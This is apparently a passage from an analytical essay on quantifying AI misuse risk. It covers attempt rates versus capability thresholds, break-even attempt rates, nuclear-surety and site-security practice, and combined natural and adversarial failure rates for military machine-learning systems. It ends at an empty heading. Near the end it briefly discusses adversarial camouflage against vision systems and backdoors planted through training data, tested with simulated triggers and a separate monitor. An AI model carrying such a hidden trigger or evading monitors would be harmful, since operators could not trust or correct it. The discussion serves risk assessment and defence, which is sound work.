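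Developers also have a financial interest in low estimates. Righetti had no model to sell, yet his main text and appendix give attempt rates for science graduates that differ by a factor of thirty. A developer could use the lower rate instead of the higher one, cutting its estimated risk by 97% while still citing a serious source. It could also choose an easy capability test or stop a trial early, but another laboratory with access to the model can repeat a capability test. An outside reviewer who doubts an attempt rate can usually offer only a different judgement.

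For reasons like these, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Assuming an attempt is made also sets aside the question of how release would change people's intentions, but leaves it unanswered.

### What a threshold per attempt cannot settle

A developer with limited money for safeguards has to decide which misuse to guard against first, and it may choose wrongly if it compares only the expected harm per attempt. Suppose a fraud costs its victim $100,000, an attack on a payment system would cost $10 billion, and a model adds five percentage points to the chance of success in each. The model adds $5,000 of expected harm per attempted fraud and $500 million per attempted attack, so the attack looks 100,000 times worse. But if criminals attempt the fraud 20,000 times a year and the attack once in a century, the model adds $100 million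 of expected harm a year through fraud and $5 million through the attack. The attack would have to be attempted once every five years for the two annual figures to be equal.

A regulator who cares most about very large losses might still rank the attack first, but would also need to know how often people attempt it.

A model's benefits accumulate over time, whereas a conditional risk applies to one attempt, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose unrestricted access to a model would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives a year, but would also add 2,000 expected deaths per attempted attack. The benefits would then outweigh the added deaths only if attempts happened less than about once every seven years. Under its current policy, Anthropic must explain in regular Risk Reports whether benefits justify the risks that remain after safeguards. It can't do that for misuse without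 at least a rough estimate of how often people will attempt attacks.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway, the policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report. This is sensible, because that argument could justify almost any release. An assumed attempt rate can be just as convenient a justification, but the policy has no comparable procedure for it.

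A threshold that leaves out the attempt rate still depends on one. Suppose a regulator tolerates 100 expected deaths a year and sets the maximum uplift at one percentage point for an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Those numbers are consistent only if someone attempts the attack once every ten years. If the true rate is one attempt a year, the threshold allows ten times as many expected deaths as the regulator tolerates. If it is one in 1,000 years, the threshold is 100 times stricter than the regulator's limit requires and may keep useful models from researchers for little gain in safety. When a company sets a capability threshold without stating a limit on harm, outsiders can't work out which attempt rate would justify it.

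The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a less obvious assumption of this kind. It calls biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse. This is plausible for cyber crime. If successful small attacks are ten times as common as successful large ones, there is a 91% chance that the first success is a small one. But the argument depends on the relative frequency of attempts, and it works badly for an epidemic. Someone who releases a contagious virus doesn't need to cause a minor outbreak first, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the infection.

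### Solving for the break-even attempt rate

A compromise is to keep the attempt rate in the formula but solve for it instead of estimating it. If attempts and harm per success stay the same with and without the model, the marginal risk is N × (p₁ − p₀) × h. Setting this equal to the limit and rearranging gives

break-even attempt rate = limit ÷ (uplift × harm)

With a limit of 100 expected deaths a year, an uplift of two percentage points and 100,000 deaths per success, the result is

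100 ÷ (0.02 × 100,000) = 0.05 attempts a year

The model therefore reaches the limit at one attempt every 20 years. A decision-maker no longer has to produce an attempt rate from nothing and has only to judge whether the true rate is above or below that figure. Each tenfold increase in uplift or in harm makes the break-even rate ten times lower:

| Uplift | 10,000 deaths per success | 100,000 deaths per success | 1 million deaths per success |
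|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 5 a year | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 20 years |
| 2 points | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 200 years |
| 20 points | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 2,000 years |

Some of these cells make the decision easy. If the break-even rate is five attempts a year, and police and intelligence agencies have seen no sign of even one in a decade, the model is very probably within the limit, because otherwise they would have to be missing some fifty attempts. A break-even rate of one attempt in 20 years is harder to check against the record, because at that rate thirty years would still pass without an attempt about 22% of the time. Righetti cites Hadshar's estimate of about 2.5 serious efforts to obtain a pandemic agent since 1970, or roughly one in 22 years, which is too close to the break-even rate to support a confident decision either way.

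The calculation also lets different people supply the numbers they know best. The developer measures uplift, epidemiologists estimate deaths, and the government sets the limit. An intelligence agency could then say whether it believes attempts are more or less frequent than the break-even rate, without revealing its files or even its own estimate. This addresses much of the worry about self-interested developers, since the developer no longer chooses the attempt rate. But the developer still measures the uplift, and understating it by half would double the break-even rate.

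Safeguards raise the attempt rate at which a model exceeds the limit. If a filter cuts uplift from two points to half a point, the model stays within the limit until attempts reach one every five years. A decision-maker who thinks the true rate is between one attempt every ten years and one every 50 could not approve the model without the filter. With it, they could approve the model without settling the dispute about the exact rate, because the model stays within the limit across that range.

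For common crimes, the break-even rate can serve as an alarm. In the earlier fraud example, a limit of $3 million a year, an uplift of 1.5 points and a loss of $1 million give a break-even rate of 200 attempts a year. If banks report 250, the regulator knows that the expected added loss exceeds the limit and can ask for stronger safeguards. For a catastrophic attack with a break-even rate of one attempt every 20 years, such an alarm would be useless, because the first attempt might cause the catastrophe.

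### Where the break-even rate misleads

The simple formula assumes, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case, that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. Suppose the chance of success rises from 1% to 3% and the release also doubles the number of people who try. If N₀ is the attempt rate before release, the model reaches the limit when

N₀ = limit ÷ [(2 × p₁ − p₀) × h] = 100 ÷ (0.05 × 100,000) = 0.02

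This is one attempt every 50 years instead of every 20. A regulator who used the simple formula and believed that people had been trying once every 25 years would approve the model, which would add 200 expected deaths a year, twice the limit. The regulator can repeat the calculation with the attempt rate unchanged, doubled and multiplied by five to see whether the decision changes. The corrected formula needs the chances of success with and without the model, while the simple one needs only the difference between them.

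Another error is to compare the break-even rate with attempts by the wrong people. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year if they apply to everyone in his three groups, but only a 1% yearly chance of an attack by someone capable of carrying it out. Attempts are therefore about 50 times the example's break-even rate if everyone who tries gains two points, but only a fifth of that rate if just the capable do.

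The break-even rate is also uncertain because uplift and harm are uncertain. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for uplift ran from about −10 to +7 percentage points. With 100,000 deaths per success, an uplift of seven points would give a break-even rate of one attempt every 70 years. If the uplift is zero or negative, there is no break-even rate, because no number of attempts would bring the added harm up to the limit.

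Averaging the break-even rates gives too lenient an answer. Suppose uplift is equally likely to be one point or three. The corresponding break-even rates are one in 10 years and one in 30 years, which average to one in 15. But expected harm depends on the average uplift, which is two points, so the correct answer is still one in 20 years. The analyst should average the product of uplift and harm, then divide the limit by that average.

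The break-even rate also depends on whether the limit applies to expected harm or to the chance of a very large loss. At one attempt in 20 years and two percentage points of uplift, the model causes one extra success every 1,000 years on average. If a government allowed an added chance of success of one in 10,000 a year, the break-even rate would fall to one attempt in 200 years. The limit also has to cover all the ways people might misuse the model, because ten kinds of attack, each just below its own break-even rate, would together add almost 1,000 expected deaths a year.

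The method is least useful for the worst attacks. If AI raises an attempt's chance of success by 20 percentage points and each success kills a million people, the break-even rate is one attempt in 2,000 years. Neither the public record nor an intelligence agency's files can show whether the actual rate is above or below a rate that low. The decision-maker must then either assume that someone will eventually try, which means going back to a capability threshold, or trust an estimate that can't be checked against any available evidence.

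## How military and nuclear-security assessments handle the probability of attack

People who protect aircraft, warheads and weapon stores also have to prepare for attacks they can't forecast. Most of their assessments leave out the probability of attack and measure how well the aircraft, weapon or site would withstand a specified attack or accident. But whoever decides how much protection to buy and where to put it has to consider the probability.

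### Aircraft under fire

Engineers who design combat aircraft split the chance that an enemy weapon destroys one into two factors:

P(kill) = P(hit) × P(kill | hit)

Military analysts call the chance that an aircraft is hit its susceptibility, and the chance that a hit destroys it its vulnerability. RAND used "vulnerability" more broadly, to mean roughly the product of these two probabilities. Both probabilities hold only for a specified threat, such as one missile of a known type fired at an aircraft at a known height and speed. If the missile hits 20% of the time and half of hits destroy the aircraft, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10%.

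The split is useful because different measures act on different factors, and one measure can push two factors in opposite directions. Suppose extra armour cuts the chance that a hit destroys an aircraft from 50% to 45%, but its weight slows the aircraft and raises the chance of a hit from 20% to 25%. The overall chance of loss rises from 10% to about 11%, even though a test of the armour alone would show an improvement.

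This formula doesn't include how often anyone fires. Designers don't need that number, but a commander planning a campaign does. If one flight in ten meets such a missile, the chance of loss is 1% per flight, and an aircraft that flies 100 times has a 63% chance of being lost. The commander also has some control over the number, because a different route may avoid the missiles altogether, so it would make little sense to build one commander's route into the rating of an aircraft that will serve for forty years.

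### Nuclear weapons in accidents

The US government sets numerical limits on the chance that one of its nuclear weapons detonates when nobody has armed it. The current figures are in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August:

| Condition | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in 1 billion | Weapon lifetime |
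| An accident or other abnormal environment | 1 in 1 million | Accident or exposure |
| The weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1 million | Such an event |

The limit for accidents is a conditional risk. It applies once the aircraft has crashed or the fire has started, and it does not depend on how often such accidents happen.

*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes confusion in the late 1960s over how to state the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. Some agencies calculated it conditional on an accident having occurred. Others held that they could include the probability of the accident itself, which gave a much smaller number. It was often unclear whether a figure referred to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, an assistant to the secretary of defense,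 settled the matter in 1968 with criteria that are essentially still in force.

Whether the limit includes the chance of an accident makes a large difference to the design. Suppose a weapon has an accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a one in 1,000 chance of detonating in each accident. It would meet a limit of one in a million per year that included the chance of an accident. Under Walske's limit, which assumes an accident has happened, its chance of detonating is 1,000 times too high.

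A figure that includes the accident rate can also change while the weapon stays the same. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, which must have made accidents rarer. If the formula had included the accident rate, some designs rated unsafe might immediately have been rated safe, then unsafe again if the flights had resumed.

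Anyone with an accident rate can still work out the unconditional risk. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years, or about three a year. If accidents returned to that rate, and each involved one weapon that just met the limit, an accidental nuclear detonation would happen about once every 300,000 years.

An earlier study for the Department of Defense started instead from the risk that the public would tolerate. It assumed that people would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended maximum probabilities of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. These maximums are risk thresholds of the kind that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose for AI. Engineers could design weapons to meet Walske's limits, but the limits don't show how much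 risk the whole arsenal poses.

Even a conditional limit of one in a million is far too small to confirm by experience. A safety group formed at Sandia around 1968 concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to support meaningful statistics. Engineers instead combine several safety subsystems and multiply their failure probabilities. If two subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in an accident is one in a million.

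Independence is a hard condition to meet. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. If each mechanism failed independently in one crash in 100, three or more would fail in only about one crash in 250,000. It is more likely that the same forces defeated all three.

### Deliberate acts against a weapon

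Sabotage is even harder to assess with this kind of multiplication, because anyone who understands the safety mechanisms will look for a way to defeat them together. The published rules therefore don't apply the one-in-a-million limit to sabotage or theft. The Department of Energy treats an unauthorised act as a safety matter if the person meant no harm, and as a matter of "use control" if the act was deliberate and malevolent. A separate department order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers deliberate acts.

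For those, the department requires "positive measures", meaning design features, procedures and other controls that prevent the outcome. It concedes that the word "prevent" implies an assurance that nobody can guarantee. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) takes the same approach to weapons in military hands. It sets four standards that begin with "prevent" and gives no numerical limit.

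The numbers for use control are delay times. A classified attachment to the energy department's order specifies how long the equipment must delay someone who tries to use a weapon without authority. Clymer and colleagues also express AI safeguards as the extra time an attacker needs. Engineers can test a delay, and its value doesn't depend on a forecast of how many people will try, although it does depend on guards arriving before the time runs out.

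The categories of accident and attack overlap somewhat. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, lists a strike by a bullet or missile among the abnormal environments, alongside lightning and shipboard fires. The one-in-a-million limit can therefore apply to an attack, but it covers only what the weapon does when a bullet hits it, not how likely someone is to shoot.

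### System safety and cyber testing

Nuclear weapons have their own rules, but the US military uses a common method for the safety of everything it buys, from trucks to software. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. (AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023.) Assessors choose one of four severity categories and one of six levels of probability, then read the risk level from a matrix:

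| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million.

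The standard's risk matrix does not cover hostile action, although it resembles the assessment of likelihood and severity that AI risk thresholds call for. The standard defines a mishap as an event resulting in *unintentional* death, injury or damage, and its foreword describes its purpose as protection from accidents. The matrix therefore covers a fuel tank that may catch fire in a hard landing, while aircraft survivability engineers assess the risk of enemy fire igniting the same tank.

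Assessing accidents and combat separately can undervalue a measure that helps with both. Suppose a fire-suppression system costs $50,000 per aircraft and saves an average of $30,000 in accidents and $30,000 in combat. Neither saving alone justifies the cost, but together they do. Calculating the combat saving requires an estimate of how often the enemy will hit the aircraft, because the saving is averaged over all aircraft, whether or not they come under fire.

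The matrix is also too coarse for calculating expected harm. "Catastrophic" begins at one death or a loss of $10 million and has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same rating as an equally likely one that could kill 300 passengers. The matrix is mainly used to decide who must accept the residual risk. An official with the right authority has to do so before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users has to agree if the level is Serious or High.

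For software, the department adds a matrix that omits probability. Assessors combine the severity of a possible mishap with how much control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the code. AI developers' capability thresholds similarly omit probability.

The military tests defences against hackers separately from system safety. In an adversarial assessment, a team playing the enemy tries to disrupt a system while its normal operators carry out a mission. Observers record how far the team gets and whether the operators notice and recover. The result is conditional on an attack because the testers have arranged one. It also depends on the team's skill and the time it has, a problem AI developers also face with red teams.

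### The design basis threat

At sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material for them, the usual equation for security risk has three terms:

security risk = P(attack) × [1 − P(defence succeeds)] × consequence

*Methodology for Combined Nuclear Security and Safety Risk Analysis* (Chirayath and Hawila, 2016) describes a three-term equation as the usual way to evaluate an attack or theft. The equation has the form N × p × h, with p, the attacker's chance of success, written as the defence's chance of failure.

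Planners often set the probability of attack to one. They work from a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, with details such as their number, weapons and skills. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024) requires sites with the most important assets to carry out vulnerability assessments based on this threat and record how effective their defences are. Officials must then accept any remaining security risk. The Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016) has a classified version and a controlled one, and the public can read neither.

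The departments test defences with force-on-force exercises, in which one group plays the attackers and the guards try to stop them. If the guards win 18 of 20 exercises, their estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. The site can narrow this wide interval by running more exercises, but it can't learn from them how often real attackers will come.

An exercise also cannot measure deterrence, because it begins after the attackers have decided to attack. This is a serious omission, because the Department of Defense calls deterrence the overall goal of its security system for nuclear weapons. If a visible new barrier persuades half of would-be attackers not to attack but does little to slow the rest, it may halve the risk without changing the test score.

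Planners who use a design basis threat also have to judge likelihood. They decide that a site must defeat a team of one size but not a team three times as large, perhaps because the larger attack seems too unlikely or the defence would cost too much. Either way, they treat attacks up to the chosen size as certain and ignore larger ones. A capability threshold for AI contains a similar hidden judgement, and calculating the attempt rate that would justify the threshold reveals that judgement.

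### The 2011 review of nuclear-site security

After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Energy expanded security at its weapon sites, and costs rose at an unsustainable rate. Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the weapons, to ask the National Academies for advice, particularly on whether to use probabilistic risk assessment. Nuclear engineers use this method to estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it.

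The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) advises against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security "at this time". It concludes that defining the risks more precisely would not significantly improve planning, mainly because there is "no comprehensive analytical basis" for defining attackers' possible strategies or their probabilities.

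In stating that finding, the summary refers to the strategies' "probabilities of success", whereas the executive summary refers only to the "probabilities associated with them". The difference matters because, if the committee also doubted the probabilities of success, its objection applies to more than the attack rate. A planner who assumes an attack still has to choose a strategy for the attackers and estimate whether it would work. Exercises help with strategies that somebody has thought of, but a 90% success rate for the defenders against those gives little assurance that they would stop attackers who use a different one.

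Most of the committee's recommendations therefore concern the range of attacks that planners consider. It advised the department to:

- write down specific objectives that an attacker might have, as seen from the attacker's side;
- consider a wider range of capabilities, strategies and tactics, and use creative methods to generate scenarios;
- keep track of what information about each site an attacker could obtain;
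- define an overall strategy for deterrence, and have specialists evaluate it.

It also recommended a "total systems approach", which means studying how the protective measures depend on one another. In an invented example, two alarms that each miss 10% of intruders would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. But if they share a power cable, an intruder can disable both by cutting it. An analyst can discover the shared cable without estimating the probability that anyone will cut it.

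The case for this advice is hard to judge from outside, because the committee considered its findings too sensitive for the public version. The committee did, however, recommend borrowing some techniques from probabilistic risk assessment, and it thought that understanding risks and uncertainties better could help the agency allocate limited resources. But it held that such methods can't remove cultural or organisational barriers to better security or determine how much nuclear security should cost, and that the government has to decide how much risk to accept.

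### Dividing money between sites and threats

Assuming an attack works least well for allocating security resources. Durán, Wyss and colleagues, in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, accept that the likelihood of attack is extremely uncertain and depends on psychological factors that nobody can quantify. Yet they report that the most common measure of a security system, its probability of success against the design basis threat, "performs poorly in cost-benefit analysis".

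The following invented case shows one way this can happen. A site can afford one of two upgrades, which cost the same:

| Upgrade | Defence fails against the design basis threat | Defence fails against a larger team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% |
| Better alarms | 5% | 80% |
| Stronger vault | 10% | 40% |

The vault prevents 40 successes in every 100 attacks by the larger team, while the alarms prevent only five in every 100 by the smaller one. The usual measure shows no benefit from the vault, because the site's score against the design basis threat stays at 90%. But if a success by either team does the same harm, the vault is the better purchase as long as larger teams attack more than one-eighth as often as smaller ones.

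A planner can choose between the upgrades knowing only the ratio of attack rates, because an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor cancels out. The planner may have no idea whether sites will face an attack every ten years or every 1,000, but still be fairly sure that attacks by large teams are much rarer than attacks by small ones, or that one site is a more attractive target than another.

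Deciding whether to buy either upgrade requires an absolute attack rate, though perhaps only a rough one. Suppose the alarms cost $1 million a year and a successful theft would do $100 billion of harm. The alarms would then reduce the average harm from each attack by the smaller team by $5 billion, so they are worth buying if such attacks happen more than once in 5,000 years. An official can reasonably approve them without a precise forecast. If they cost $100 million a year, the break-even rate would be one attack in 50 years, and the official would need to know whether attacks are more frequent than that, which nobody can determine.

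Ratios are less reliable when attackers respond to the defences, which was the central issue in the academic dispute over terrorism formulas. Suppose two sites hold equally valuable material, and attacks succeed 30% of the time at the first and 20% at the second. A $50 million upgrade would cut the first site's rate to 10%. If attackers keep targeting that site, their success rate falls by 20 percentage points. If they see the upgrade and move to the second site, it falls by only 10 points, so an allocation based on past attack rates would rest on an estimate twice the actual benefit.

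AI developers face the same difficulty when they divide a budget for safeguards. They have some statistics for comparing fraud with intrusions, but when they compare either of those with an engineered epidemic, even the ratio may be wrong by a factor of 100.

### What data on rare attacks can support

In 2009 the Department of Defense asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, how well the country could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. The department hoped for models that would help it intervene long before an attack. JASON reported in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody had documented a credible way to do this. A model that predicts a particular unprecedented attack can't be tested until the attack happens, and JASON held that the government can't rely on untested models. JASON also thought it misguided to relax normal scientific standards because of the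 urgency of the threat, as some people had proposed.

It was more hopeful about estimating how often attacks of a given size will occur. Seismologists can't say when an earthquake will strike, but they know that each step up the Richter scale is about ten times rarer, and engineers use such figures in building codes. JASON applied the same idea to terrorism, using a study by Clauset and others of 28,445 attacks between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 9,101 killed somebody. The number of deaths roughly follows a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills exactly x people is proportional to

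x^(−2.38)

at the upper end of the range. JASON notes that an attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 240 times less likely. That is the ratio for two exact death tolls. For attacks that kill *at least* a given number, the exponent is smaller by one, and a tenfold increase makes them only about 24 times rarer.

The attack on New York in September 2001, which killed 2,749 people, was consistent with this curve. JASON calculates a 23% chance that at least one attack of that size would occur during the period studied. This corresponds to an average of 0.26 such attacks in 38.5 years, or about 0.07 in ten years, which gives JASON's estimate of a 7% chance in the next decade. For attacks ten times deadlier, the curve implies a chance of about 0.3% per decade. An analyst who mistakenly used the factor of 240 would get 0.03%.

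The same curve gives a rough idea of how more attempts and more harm per attack affect the chance of the worst outcomes. If the number of attacks of every size doubled, the chance of one on the scale of September 2001 would rise from 7% to about 13% per decade. If the number stayed the same but each attack killed twice as many people, the chance would rise to about 16%, because some attacks that used to fall short would now reach that scale. Either change would double the average number of deaths per decade, so that average would not distinguish between them.

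JASON treated the estimate with caution. The estimate assumes that the rate of attacks stays constant, which it probably won't, although Clauset and colleagues saw little change from one two-year period to another. It also treats bombs, guns and knives as one population, even though each has its own distribution. Nobody can check the estimate in a useful time, because even if it is right, there was a 93% chance that the following decade would pass without such an attack.

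The most serious weakness of a curve fitted to past attacks is that it leaves out any kind of attack that has not happened yet. JASON's example is a terrorist nuclear attack, which could be very rare and still be far more common than the curve implies for attacks that kill as many people. To extrapolate from small events to large ones, an analyst needs enough small events to test the model and some reason to think the large ones have the same causes.

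There are plenty of small cyberattacks to count, but they may not have the same causes as the large ones. Criminals after money commit most of the small attacks, while states were behind WannaCry and NotPetya. There are no small engineered epidemics to count, and the record of bombings is a poor substitute because a bomb can kill only people near it, whereas a virus can spread to people who were nowhere near its release.

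## Merging natural and attack-caused failures in military machine learning

Military rules mostly treat accidents and enemy action separately. That is hard to do for a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise objects, because the weather and the enemy can cause the same mistake. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage meant to deceive it.

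The system therefore has two failure rates. One is its natural failure rate, which is how often it fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. The other is its failure rate when an enemy manipulates its inputs, which may be thousands of times higher. The official who decides whether troops can use the weapon could ask for both rates, or for one residual-risk figure that combines them.

### Combining the two failure rates

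Let a be the share of uses in which the enemy is manipulating the system's inputs. The overall failure rate is

failure rate = (1 − a) × p(natural) + a × p(attacked)

Suppose testers run 30,000 random trials of a system and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.0001, it would pass that many trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p(natural) is no higher than 0.0001. They also find a camouflage pattern that makes the system fail half the time, so p(attacked) is 0.5.

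| Share of uses under attack | Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses | Share of failures due to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02% | 0.0002 | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | about 0.005 | 51 | 98% |
| 20% | about 0.1 | 1,001 | 99.9% |

When the enemy interferes with one use in 5,000, attacks cause half the failures. When it interferes with 1% of uses, further work on natural failures is nearly pointless. Cutting p(natural) tenfold, to below 0.00001, would lower the overall failure rate by less than 2%, while halving p(attacked) would lower it by almost half. Showing that p(natural) is that low would also take 300,000 trials.

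The analyst has to define a and p(attacked) consistently. If the enemy paints the pattern on 20% of its vehicles, but the painted side is visible to the system half the time, only 10% of uses are under attack in the sense the testers measured. The failure rate is about 0.05, and an analyst who entered 20% would get twice that.

An enemy may also have several methods, such as camouflage, jamming and breaking into the weapon's network. The National Academies warn in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that ordinary attacks on software and networks may be a larger risk than the new kinds aimed at machine learning. With several methods the formula becomes

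failure rate = (1 − a₁ − a₂ − …) × p(natural) + a₁ × p₁ + a₂ × p₂ + …

Combinations of attack methods need their own terms in the calculation. Camouflage and jamming might each cause a 10% failure rate alone but 60% together, if the weapon normally uses its radio link to check its camera images.

The formula also treats all failures as equally harmful. A natural failure might waste a missile on a rock, while an enemy can choose the most harmful failure, such as making the weapon ignore an approaching tank. If a natural failure costs $100,000 on average and an attack-caused one costs $1 million, the expected loss at a = 1% is about $5,000 per use. If every failure cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about $500.

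### What random trials and worst-case searches show

If testers draw their scenes at random from the conditions in which troops will use the weapon, the failure rate in the trials is a fair guide to the failure rate in the field. But 30,000 trials on clear days give almost no evidence of how often the weapon will fail in fog. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test evidence supports a claim about a weapon in service only as far as the test matches real operations.

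The system also has to stay the same. Richard and colleagues study AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may remember earlier work, so an agent that passed its tests one week may behave differently the next. An updated system is strictly a new one, even if it has no memory. If 30,000 trials take two months and the developer updates the software every month, the testers can't finish testing one version before the next replaces it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists such rapid changes and models' sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

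A worst-case search looks for any input that makes the system fail. Testers start with a scene that the system gets right, change it in whatever way brings the system closer to a mistake, and repeat. Finding such an input proves that the system can fail but doesn't show how often that input will occur. For example, a pattern might occur by chance in one scene in a million and always make the system fail. Thirty thousand random trials would have only a 3% chance of including it, and it would rarely cause failures in ordinary use. But an enemy who had found the pattern could paint it on every vehicle and make the system fail every time.

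Failing to find a vulnerability proves much less than finding one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out, in discussing safety, that it is far easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. Mathematical proofs could in principle rule out some attacks, but according to the National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they cover only narrow kinds of manipulation and don't work for large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, and the report lists tests that estimate error rates separately from tests that look for vulnerabilities.

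Testers can estimate p(attacked) by applying the best attack they have found to a random sample of scenes. If it fools the system in 50 scenes out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. A hundred trials are enough here because the failures are so common. The assumed rate of 0.5 is plausible. The National Academies report that researchers have not raised accuracy under attack much above 70% on RobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to such attacks. The systems therefore still misread nearly 30% of images, including some they would have misread without an attack. Benchmark attacks alter the image itself, which an enemy in the field usually can't do, but researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects.

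The interval from 40% to 60% accounts only for sampling error. An enemy may find a better attack than the testers did, or may be less skilled and do worse, and the testers could not learn which by running more trials of the same attack. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists mistaken assumptions about the adversary as a limitation of adversarial testing.

Some useful methods for finding hazards don't directly yield probabilities, so their results can't go straight into the mixture formula. The same guidebook describes a team that studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews. By working through how each control command could lead to danger, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

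Random trials are least informative about a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an enemy plants by tampering with the training data. The system works normally until a particular trigger appears, so it can pass 30,000 trials and still fail whenever the enemy wants. The National Academies consider it impossible in practice to test every trigger. They suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack, make the system fail and check whether a separate monitor notices. Catching 18 of 20 simulated failures would show how well the monitor detects those failures, but not whether the enemy has planted a real backdoor.

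The merged figure adds a statistical upper limit on natural failures to a failure rate measured against known attacks, weighted by a forecast of what the enemy will do. The 95% confidence applies only to the limit on natural failures, which contribute 2% of the total at a = 1%.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

If every copy of a weapon runs the same software, a pattern that fools one copy will probably fool them all. The mixture formula averages over uses, so it can't show whether failures happen one at a time or together.

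Suppose an army uses 100 of the weapons in each battle. The enemy could disguise a random 1% of its vehicles in every battle, or all of them in one battle out of 100 and none in the rest. The overall failure rate is about 0.005 either way. With random disguises, nine battles out of ten have at most one failure, and ten failures in a battle would almost never happen. If the enemy saves its disguises for one battle, about 50 of the 100 weapons fail in it, and the army may lose.

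Natural failures can cluster too. Suppose the 30,000 trials took place over 30 days, 1,000 a day, and the weather largely determines whether the system works. The test is then closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000. If the system works on all 30 days, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one day in ten.

### An enemy who learns of a weakness

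An enemy who discovers that a pattern works has a strong incentive to use it more often. If the rate of use, *a*, rises from 1% to 20%, the failure rate rises from about 0.005 to about 0.1, even though the weapon is unchanged. The same link affects misuse estimates when an AI model that improves the chance of success also attracts more attackers.

The damage then depends on how quickly the army notices. At a = 20%, it suffers about 100 failures if it stops using the weapon after 1,000 uses and about 1,000 if it continues to 10,000. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test organisations to support monitoring in service. Its examples include automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends that red teams keep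 attacking a weapon after troops start using it. A merged figure calculated before the weapon enters service does not reflect the benefit of fast repairs unless the analyst also models how long the weakness would last.

An enemy that knows a trick might save it for a decisive battle, because using it may reveal it. The value of a could then stay near zero through years of patrols and skirmishes and be close to one on the day of that battle. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the enemy is unaware of the trick.

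An enemy can also raise the failure rate without using deceptive patterns. As the National Academies explain, machine learning tends to keep its overall error rate low by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose 99% of scenes are common, with a failure rate of 0.00005, and 1% are rare, with a failure rate of 0.00505. The average is 0.0001, as in the trials. If the enemy makes half of all scenes rare by moving only in bad weather, the average rises to about 0.0026. An analyst could reasonably count the extra failures as natural, because the fog is real, or as attack-caused, because the enemy chose to move in it.

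This also limits forecasts based on past improvement. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes plotting failures over time to predict when a weapon will be reliable enough, but it warns that most models used for this don't account for changes in the environment. A new enemy tactic is such a change, and the National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve as rapidly as cyber attacks did in the early 2000s.

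### The case for one risk

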